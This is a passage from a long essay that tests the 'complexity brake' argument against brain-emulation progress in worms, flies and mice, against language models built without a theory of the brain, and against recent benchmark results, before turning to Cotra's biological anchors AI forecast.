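The complexity brake concerns the pace of research, so the length of the genome cannot show whether the brake is real. Since 2011, neuroscientists have mapped and simulated enough of the nervous systems of worms, flies and mice to give some idea of how hard it is to turn a map of a brain into a working model.

### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves observed that better instruments keep revealing more variety among neurons. They wrote that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). If so, faster tools need not bring faster understanding, because every answer adds more to explain. AI Impacts lists their examples of irregular progress, which include the discovery of long-term potentiation, in which a connection between neurons grows stronger with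 use.

Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes a comparison to explain why a scan is not enough to copy a brain. Even with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, a programmer could not simulate its flight without also knowing how the parts work together. Similarly, a wiring diagram of a brain shows the connections between neurons but not what each neuron does with the signals it receives.

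Kurzweil replied in 2011 that engineers can model a repeated structure by its function, and gave the pancreas as an example. The pancreas contains a huge number of insulin-releasing cells, each with complicated chemistry. But an engineer who wants to control blood sugar needs only the rule that relates sugar to insulin, and the same rule applies to every cell. Artificial pancreases, which pair a glucose sensor with an insulin pump, work without copying the chemistry.

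This works for the pancreas because doctors know what it does and can measure both sugar and insulin. For most brain regions, nobody can state the equivalent rule, and Allen and Greaves expected the search for such rules to get harder.

In July 2001, Kurzweil allowed thirty years, until July 2031, for detailed models of the brain's regions, and called this "a conservative scenario". He said at the time that the speed and cost-effectiveness of brain scanning were doubling every year.

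*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model of a brain a simulation if it matches the brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the real memory or report that it had none. To build an emulation, researchers need a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

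### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues in Cambridge, England, published its connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons, in 1986 after about 15 years of work. They cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices through an electron microscope and traced each neuron from print to print with coloured pens, because their computer had too little memory (64 kilobytes) to do the job. The map combined slices from five animals. It included about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and 600 gap junctions, where current flows directly between cells.

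Forty years later, nobody has built a simulated worm that biologists accept as complete. OpenWorm, an open project that began around 2011, joined a model of the neurons to a physical model of the body, and its worm can crawl. Zanichelli and colleagues explain why it got little further. A simulation needs the electrical properties of each neuron and the strength of each connection, and biologists had measured these in only a few worm cells, so OpenWorm borrowed values from other animals. In the version its members described in 2018, signals also ran only from the neurons to the body. The simulated worm could not sense its surroundings, so it could not follow a smell or learn.

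In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, a simulated worm that zigzags towards a chemical and senses the change in concentration as it moves. They checked five of the model's 136 neurons against electrical recordings, then adjusted the properties of the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. Many different settings could produce similar activity, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the connections are right.

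*Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 revision of the worm's map, warned that a wiring diagram was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light, switched on one neuron at a time and filmed the others using a protein that glows when a neuron is active. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of all ordered pairs in the animal, and measured whether each signal excited or inhibited its target, how strong it was and how long it lasted.

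The signals differed from the predictions of models based on the worm's anatomy. By testing mutant worms, Randi and colleagues showed that part of the difference came from signals that travel outside synapses. Neurons release small molecules called neuropeptides, which can drift to other cells and act on any that have the right receptor. An electron microscope shows no connection between the releasing cell and the receiving one. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and by 2023 biologists had identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them.

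This is the best evidence for the complexity brake. Biologists had known the wiring of a very simple nervous system for 37 years when a closer look showed that a second signalling network mattered too. But the new measurements also help modellers. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of the neurons that control crawling. Its builders stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the responses with the measured ones, which was impossible before 2023.

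Critics of brain emulation often cite the lack of a worm emulation. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. While it crawls, its head swings sideways by nearly twice its own width every second. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in worms held still and less than a third in worms that can move. Worms also differ from one another more than is often assumed. Mostly the same neurons touch in every worm, but as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synapses can differ between two worms, which makes recordings harder to combine.

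Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' next activity, and the predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. The rate at which errors shrank as the dataset grew suggests that predicting 180 steps would take about 8,400 worms, or roughly thirty times as much data to predict nine times as far ahead. This would slow progress only mildly, since thirtyfold growth is about five doublings. If the supply of recordings grew exponentially, the length of the predictions would too, at about two-thirds of the rate. However, the estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and predicting a worm's neural activity is not the same as explaining it.

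### The fly

A fruit fly's brain has about 139,000 neurons, 460 times as many as the worm's whole body. In October 2024 FlyWire, a large collaboration led from Princeton, published a connectome of an adult female fly's brain with roughly 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people corrected the errors. Schons says the corrections take 20 to 30 minutes per neuron. At that rate, the whole brain would take 46,000 to 70,000 hours, or 23 to 35 years of full-time work.

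Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a model of the whole brain while knowing very little about the individual neurons. Each model neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting level. When another neuron fires, the voltage eventually changes by about

**ΔV = ± w × n**

where n is the number of synapses from the firing neuron and w is a constant that is the same for the entire brain. The sign is positive if the firing neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them, which a program inferred from the microscope images. Once the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Suppose that w is 0.3 millivolts and the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. A signal arriving through ten synapses raises the voltage by 3 millivolts, so three such signals in quick succession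 make the neuron fire.

Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and noted which others became active. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to sugar in real flies and neurons that a fly needs to start feeding. They also used the model to predict which neurons would trigger the motor neurons for feeding, then activated those neurons in living flies with light and watched whether the flies extended their mouthparts. Stimulating touch sensors on the model's antennae activated the small circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae.

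These results count against a strong version of the complexity brake. Real fly neurons are far more complicated than the model's, but the extra detail evidently matters little for some tasks, which is consistent with Kurzweil's pancreas argument. But feeding and grooming are favourable cases, because the paths from sensor to muscle are fairly short and biologists had studied them for years. Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was inactive during the feeding test, and that the model doesn't fly, socialize or learn.

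### A simulated fly brain in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the claim, and Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm online that the company had "uploaded" a fly.

*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how Eon Systems joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's body. When the body touches sugar or virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and uses it to set the fly's speed and direction or start it grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies,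 move the legs. The fly's new position changes what it senses, and the cycle repeats.

A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon used only a few. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each of those few affects the body. They acknowledged that the simulated visual activity currently has little influence on the fly's behaviour, and that the model largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning, all of which change how a real fly reacts to the same taste.

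Critics objected that the body model produces most of the simulated fly's behaviour. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body model's controllers would turn almost any signal into plausible walking, so the video can't show whether the brain model is right. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants modellers to compare the activity inside the model with activity in living flies.

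The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington that makes a similar point. The team connected a simulated worm connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, so realistic walking is very weak evidence that a model contains a fly's brain. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly is not a full copy and suggested calling it an "embodied model".

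The two models differ somewhat in how they link brain to body. Brunton's team found the link through training, while Eon says it chose descending neurons whose roles earlier experiments had established. (The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, but Eon's own account mentions only imitation and settings chosen by hand.) So the fly connectome may well determine when Eon's fly grooms or turns, even if it does not produce the steps. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested testing this by connecting the neurons at random and seeing whether the fly does the same things. If a randomly connected brain still made the fly groom when dusty and eat when it tasted sugar, the connectome would be contributing nothing.

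### The mouse and the Human Brain Project

In 2025 MICrONS, a consortium funded by the US government, published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, roughly 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain. That volume has about 120,000 neurons, slightly fewer than a fly's whole brain, but 523 million synapses, about ten times as many as the fly's. Programs did nearly all of the tracing, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Proofreading one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, checking all 120,000 by hand would take one person about 2,400 years of full-time work.

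Before mapping the tissue, the MICrONS team recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos. The team compared this activity with the wiring and found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other. Modellers need general rules like this to work out what a neuron does from its place in the map.

In a 2009 talk, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said that scientists could build a human brain in a computer within ten years. The European Commission chose his proposal, the Human Brain Project, for one of its largest research programmes, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the project's aims and management, and the project soon replaced its leadership and gave less priority to simulating a whole brain. It ended in 2023 after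 spending about €600 million. It had produced brain atlases and shared computing services but had not simulated a human brain.

Markram's laboratory simulated pieces of rodent brain, not a human brain. In 2015 his group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a piece of rat cortex. Nobody had mapped that tissue's connections one by one, so the group generated most of them from statistical rules.

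The forecast would have failed even with faster computers. Schons describes a 2024 experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai, where researchers simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. But the researchers did not know how the neurons in a human brain connect, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

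### The microprocessor experiment

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether neuroscientists' usual methods would explain how the brain works if neuroscientists had all the data they wanted. Jonas and Kording applied those methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran many early home computers and that engineers understand completely. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip through a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its roughly 3,500 transistors. Jonas and Kording simulated it running three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour.

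Neurologists learn about brain regions by studying patients with injuries, so Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling some had no effect, disabling others stopped every game, and disabling others stopped only one. Each transistor in the last group performs a tiny step in some general operation, such as adding two numbers, and only one of the games happened to depend on that step. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

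Other standard analyses were no more helpful. Some transistors switched most often when the latest dot on the screen had a particular brightness, much as some neurons in the visual cortex respond best to a particular image, but these transistors had no special role in producing brightness. Averaging the activity over patches of the chip gave rhythms like those in brain recordings, but Jonas and Kording could learn little from them about what the chip was computing. A program that searched for common patterns did find the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but none of the methods revealed how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

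A chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain, which usually keeps working when a single cell dies. Neuroscientists also design experiments to test particular ideas, and someone who suspected that the chip contained an adding circuit could have looked for one. But standard analyses did not explain the chip even though Jonas and Kording had a complete map, perfect recordings and unlimited experiments, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

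The experiment also exposes a weakness in Allen and Greaves's argument. The simulated chip ran the games correctly even though the analyses had failed to explain how it worked. Its programmers needed only the wiring diagram and the rule that a transistor follows. In principle, someone could copy a brain in the same way, without a theory of thought.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the task into scanning a particular brain and learning the rules by which neurons compute and change over time. One simple rule covers every transistor in the 6502, but brains have many types of neuron, and their connections change with experience. The fly model suggests that a crude rule is enough for some circuits, while the worm measurements suggest that the rule for others has to include signals that wiring diagrams don't show.

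### The cost of a map

Progress in mapping is much easier to measure than progress in understanding. The table compares what researchers have mapped and recorded so far, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Connections mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | about 300 | all | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | whole brain scanned, tracing under way | about 80% of the brain |
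| Fruit fly | 140,000 | all | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | less than 0.0001% of the brain | very small samples |

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. The cost fell 165-fold in about 39 years, halving roughly every five years. Kurzweil had expected brain scanning to improve about five times as fast.

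For mice, Schons puts the cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron. To map a complete mouse connectome for $1 billion, the total cost would have to fall to about $10 per neuron. A human connectome for the same money would require about one cent per neuron. If costs keep falling at the historical rate, reaching the mouse target would take another 35 years, and reaching the human target would take more than 50 years after that.

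Newer methods may speed this up greatly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it $7–21 billion. Google Research has since released PATHFINDER, a program that checks whether a traced neuron has a biologically plausible shape, and Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That would cut Wellcome's proofreading estimate to $90–260 million. Schons thinks $100 million could now pay for the whole map. He also counts on expansion microscopy, in which a swelling gel enlarges the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can show synapses, and on protein labels that give each neuron its own combination of colours.

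*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that mapping a brain will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030. The cost would have to fall a hundredfold in five years, and the last hundredfold fall took more than thirty. The projection is still unproven, because nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain with the new methods.

Mapping a human brain would take much more work. Wellcome's plan would use 20 electron microscopes for five years to image a mouse brain of about 440 cubic millimetres. A human brain has a volume of 1 to 1.5 million cubic millimetres, so imaging it at the same rate would take more than 11,000 years. In the largest human sample so far, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* extrapolates this to 300 billion hours for the whole brain. An 80-fold reduction would still leave nearly 4 billion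 hours. Schons estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion, assuming automatic proofreading and today's equipment prices.

### Recording living brains

Modellers also need to know what the neurons in the map do, and recording their activity has much harder limits than mapping them. Researchers can take years to slice and photograph a dead brain, but they have to record a living one while it works. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of neural activity researchers can record per second has grown about 100-fold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. The best mouse recordings sample a million neurons about 20 times a second. Sampling all 70 million neurons in the mouse brain 200 times a second, fast enough to catch individual firings, would require 700 times as many measurements per second.

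If the trend continued, recording would reach that level in about 24 years. The trend may well not continue, because light does not penetrate far into brain tissue and inserting enough electrodes would destroy the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

They hope instead to learn how structure relates to activity in small animals, then use that relationship to infer from maps alone what neurons in larger brains do. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia Research Campus and Google have recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and scanned the same animal's brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons calls the plan to infer activity from structure speculative, and it could fail if the relationship differs much between fish and mammals. If it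 works, it will provide the kind of functional rule that Kurzweil's pancreas argument depends on.

Kurzweil's deadline of July 2031 now looks unlikely to be met. Even for mice, existing models cover only parts of the brain, such as a column of about 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex, and the human data are much poorer. Kurzweil did not specify how closely the models had to match the brain, so less exact ones might count as success. But engineers would still need to know what each of several hundred brain regions does, and neuroscientists are unlikely to have worked that out by then.

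Schons expects a good emulation of an insect or a young fish within three to eight years. His optimistic estimate is about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s, though he allows that a human emulation could cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years. The report's online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), discloses that his co-author Shiu owns shares in Eon.

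The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise reports that scientists now expect human brain emulation to happen eventually, but probably not for a few decades. Paul Allen founded the institute eight years before he and Greaves described the complexity brake. They thought it unlikely that anyone would duplicate a human brain by 2045, and even Schons's optimistic date is slightly later.

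## Language models as AI built without a theory of the brain

Engineers could build something equivalent to a brain from scratch instead of understanding or duplicating one. Allen and Greaves expected this to be slow too, because the AI of 2011 was narrow and brittle. A program that played excellent chess could not play any other game. Medical programs that stored detailed knowledge of the body could not infer that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

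That was a fair description of AI at the time. But their forecast also assumed that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", as they wrote in a passage that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints. The complexity brake is a reason to expect this understanding to come slowly, but not a reason to think that engineers need it before they can build such software.

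Cannon (2011) rejected the assumption within days in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. He had in mind simulations built from brain scans, but the AI that later disproved the assumption was not built from them.

### How training replaces design

A language model starts out as a network whose weights are random numbers, so its predictions are useless. Suppose the training text includes "the tightrope walker has excellent balance", and the model gives the last word a probability of 1 in 10,000. For every weight w, the training program calculates how a slight increase would affect the loss, L. It then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

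**new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w**

Here ∂L/∂w is the change in loss per unit change in the weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later, developers give the model problems whose answers a computer can check and adjust the weights to make successful answers more likely.

Developers choose the network's general design, the data and the measure of success, and training finds weights that score well on that measure. The training rule contains nothing about tightropes, grammar or arithmetic, and nobody has to know how the finished network reaches its answers.

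Training can produce a method very different from anything a programmer would write. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a tiny network to add numbers on a dial with 113 positions, where 112 plus 3 gives 2. They found that the network converted the numbers into angles and combined them using trigonometric identities. It took a research project to explain how this one network did one kind of addition. Nobody has explained a whole large language model in comparable detail, yet developers have built many of them.

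The complexity brake could therefore be real without delaying this route to AI, because it slows the science of cognition, which the builders of language models don't depend on. They still need some understanding, because training works best when someone can define success and check for it easily, as a computer can check a sum or a piece of code. This requires much less than a theory of cognition, but it is harder to do for work that even experts find difficult to judge.

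### What neuroscience contributed

Engineers did have some help from brain science. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and two colleagues trace several of AI's main ideas to neuroscience. All four worked at DeepMind, an AI company whose co-founder Demis Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist.

The oldest of these ideas is the artificial neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and sends a signal that depends on the total. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that networks of simple neurons could compute logical functions. Donald Hebb suggested in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends fire together. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) traces this rule into later artificial networks with associative memory. In the 1980s, a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first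 to appreciate what backpropagation could do for AI. It efficiently calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error of a network with many layers.

Convolutional networks came partly from recordings of single cells in the visual cortex. Some of these cells respond to a simple pattern, such as an edge, in one small part of the field of view, and others pool such responses over a wider area. A convolutional network similarly applies the same small filter across an image and then pools the results. A filter covering 3 × 3 pixels needs only nine weights, whereas connecting a single neuron to every pixel of a 1,000 × 1,000 image takes a million.

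Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, owes something to experiments on animals. Once a dog has learned that a bell means food, it can learn to respond to a light that comes before the bell, even if no food follows. One explanation is that the dog updates its prediction at the light using its prediction at the bell:

**V(light) ← V(light) + α × [V(bell) − V(light)]**

V is the reward the dog expects, and α sets how fast the dog learns. A program learning Go can use the same method to improve its estimate of a position after each move, without waiting for the game to end.

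Later assessments give neuroscience less credit. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* notes that convolutional networks also depended on signal processing and better optimization, and that reinforcement learning has deep roots in control theory. Researchers noticed its resemblance to dopamine signals only afterwards. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. According to *How far is brain-inspired artificial intelligence away from brain?*, early models that closely imitated neural processes kept performing poorly, so computer scientists turned to engineering and mathematics.

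The Transformer is the most important case for language models. Hassabis and colleagues describe how research on visual attention inspired programs that look at one part of an image at a time, and connect this work to a 2014 translation system that learned which words to focus on. Transformers extended that system's method. But nobody derived their attention mechanism from circuits in the brain, as *Counterfactual Reasoning* notes, so brain research influenced them at most loosely.

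In 2017, about a month after the paper that introduced the Transformer appeared, Hassabis and colleagues predicted that ideas from neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable" for closing the gap with human intelligence. Since then, AI has advanced mainly through larger training runs, better data and engineering. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, called the weakening exchange between neuroscience and AI "a missed opportunity". Neuroscience may have more to offer, but developers have made substantial progress without it.

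This also counts against Kurzweil, who said in *The Singularity*, an interview from about 2001, that in fifteen or twenty years computers would use biologically inspired models "which we will devise largely by understanding how the brain works". The artificial neurons in the networks of 2021 were only very loosely inspired by biology, and their inventors had proposed them decades before he spoke. He expected detailed models of brain regions to guide the work, but they did not.

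Speech recognition, Kurzweil's own field, is a good example. He had offered Lloyd Watts's model of the brain's hearing regions as an early success. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, instead learned from 680,000 hours of recorded speech, about 78 years of continuous listening. Its designers used a frequency scale based on how people judge pitch, but no model of the brain.

Kurzweil had hedged by 2011, when he wrote in his reply to Allen that much of AI had "progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions" and that he hoped brain research would speed it up. He was also right in the interview that engineers would have to educate machines and could then copy what one had learned to others.

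### Results up to October 2026

Allen and Greaves's complaint about narrowness does not apply to recent models, since a single model can now write programs, answer medical questions and prove theorems. Three tests give some idea of how quickly these models have improved, though each has become hard to interpret.

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The later score is on a corrected Tier 4 of 43 problems, which Epoch issued after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain very little of the rise, because even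 if errors had made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 impossible to answer correctly, the 2025 score on the remaining problems would have been under 9 per cent.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

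Language models do worse when a computer can't check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general limit, but they fit the idea that training works best where success is easy to measure.

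METR measures how long a task an AI model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as those times increase. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, about three and a half hours. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026, about eight doublings from GPT-4 in three years.

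METR can no longer measure the best models well. If a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, the curve crosses 50 per cent beyond the longest tasks, at a point that depends on a few failures and on the formula used for the curve. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If the trend seems to flatten above 16 hours, the cause could be a shortage of long tasks rather than slower progress.

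ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptability more directly, using small games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's record of the game.

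In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The higher figure still shows what the same model can do with better support. The 37-point gap on the same games also suggests that Astra is still somewhat brittle, since only the surrounding software differed.

### Missing abilities and reliability

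Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks, calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world, and that a system needs an internal model of that world to plan its actions. He wants to train systems on video and other sensory data to predict what will happen, without predicting every pixel.

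Some of LeCun's predictions about what language models cannot learn have failed. In a January 2022 interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models could answer questions about this correctly. LeCun can reply that describing how the object moves is much easier than controlling a robot that has to catch it, and none of the three tests above involves physical action.

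He predicts that language models will stop short of human-level intelligence, but his objection doesn't extend to AI in general. The method he recommends also learns from data and doesn't require neuroscientists to explain the brain first. If he is right, human-level AI will arrive later, after developers switch methods.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has focused on reliability. He argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks make unpredictable mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and that developers should combine them with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. If the title meant that progress would stop, the next four years proved it wrong, but his criticism of the mistakes has held up better. Language models now often rely on ordinary programs to calculate or check their work, which is a step towards the combination he recommended. Expansión's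 *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he disputed the claim that Astra has general intelligence.

LeCun has given a mathematical version of the worry about mistakes. If each step of a long answer has a chance *e* of going wrong, the chance of getting through *n* steps without an error is

**(1 − e)ⁿ**

A model with an error rate of 1 per cent per step completes 100 steps correctly only 37 per cent of the time if it cannot recover from errors. If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the rate falls to 0.1 per cent and the chance of success rises to 90 per cent. A model that checks its work can therefore complete long tasks, but a small difference in how well it checks can greatly change its chance of success.

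The same reasoning gives a rough idea of the delay that unreliability could cause. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that an AI agent's chance of failing may be roughly constant for each minute that a person would need for the task. A model with a horizon of H hours would then complete a task of t hours with probability 2^(−t/H). If H is 16 hours, the model succeeds 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. To be that reliable on 16-hour tasks, it would need a horizon 69 times longer, or about six doublings. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that horizons were doubling about every four months. At that rate, six doublings would take about two years.

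This calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant and that the trend continues, and some jobs need reliability far above 99 per cent. But as long as reliability keeps improving, Marcus's objection implies a delay. He would need evidence that error rates have stopped falling to predict a halt.

### Energy and data

People learn with much less energy than machines. A brain uses about 20 watts, or roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model released in 2024, for 31 million hours of processor time on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 22 million kilowatt-hours without counting cooling, or about 6,000 times what the brain uses in those twenty years. The largest training runs since then have used considerably more.

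At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity cost about $2.2 million, and Meta had to train the model only once, so a ratio of 6,000 is less prohibitive than it sounds. If ten million people use the model, training it took about two kilowatt-hours per person, though running it for them takes additional energy. The ratio reflects a real difference between brains and computers, but it isn't by itself a reason to expect a delay, unless developers cannot get enough power for the training runs they want.

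The gap in data is larger. The organizers of BabyLM, a competition for models trained on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

LeCun has argued that this comparison misses most of what a child takes in. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, with about 2 megabytes of visual data entering the brain every second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as the largest collections of training text. But children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so sight can't explain most of the gap. Children's inherited wiring may explain more of it, as Zador argues, since a language model starts with random weights.

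The need for so much data could eventually slow progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also train models on problems that a computer generates and marks, which works well for mathematics and programming. It works less well for the habits of a particular office or the symptoms of a rare disease. A person learns these from a handful of cases, and a computer cannot produce more.

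Models can learn from a few examples to some extent. When GPT-6 Astra plays an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game, it has to work out the rules from its own moves, without a new training run. In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues identified weakness at this kind of learning as a major gap, along with the tendency of networks to forget old tasks when they train on new ones. A model that could keep what it learned while in use, without forgetting what it already knew, would need far fewer examples in advance. Until developers build one, the data gap is a reason to expect a delay in fields where examples are scarce and success is hard to check.

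## The biological anchors forecast

The brain can help forecasters even if engineers build AI without understanding how the brain works. It is the only known example of general intelligence, so the amount of computing it does gives a rough idea of how much a machine might need. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, based a forecast on this idea in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Her model represents each of the three objections as a number that a critic can change: how fast chips get cheaper, how fast algorithms improve, and how much computing a machine needs to match a person.

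Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she estimated how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 methods, then projected when someone could pay for that much computation.

### The brain's computing rate

Neurons don't perform floating-point operations, so forecasters estimate how fast a computer would have to run to do the brain's work. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, because engineers could already reproduce part of what it does. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so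 Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per gram as the retina does, which nobody has established.

Kurzweil got his range of 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second in a similar way, from working models of particular brain regions. Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the whole question in 2020. One of his methods was to count the signals that pass between neurons:

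**10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal ≈ 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s**

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

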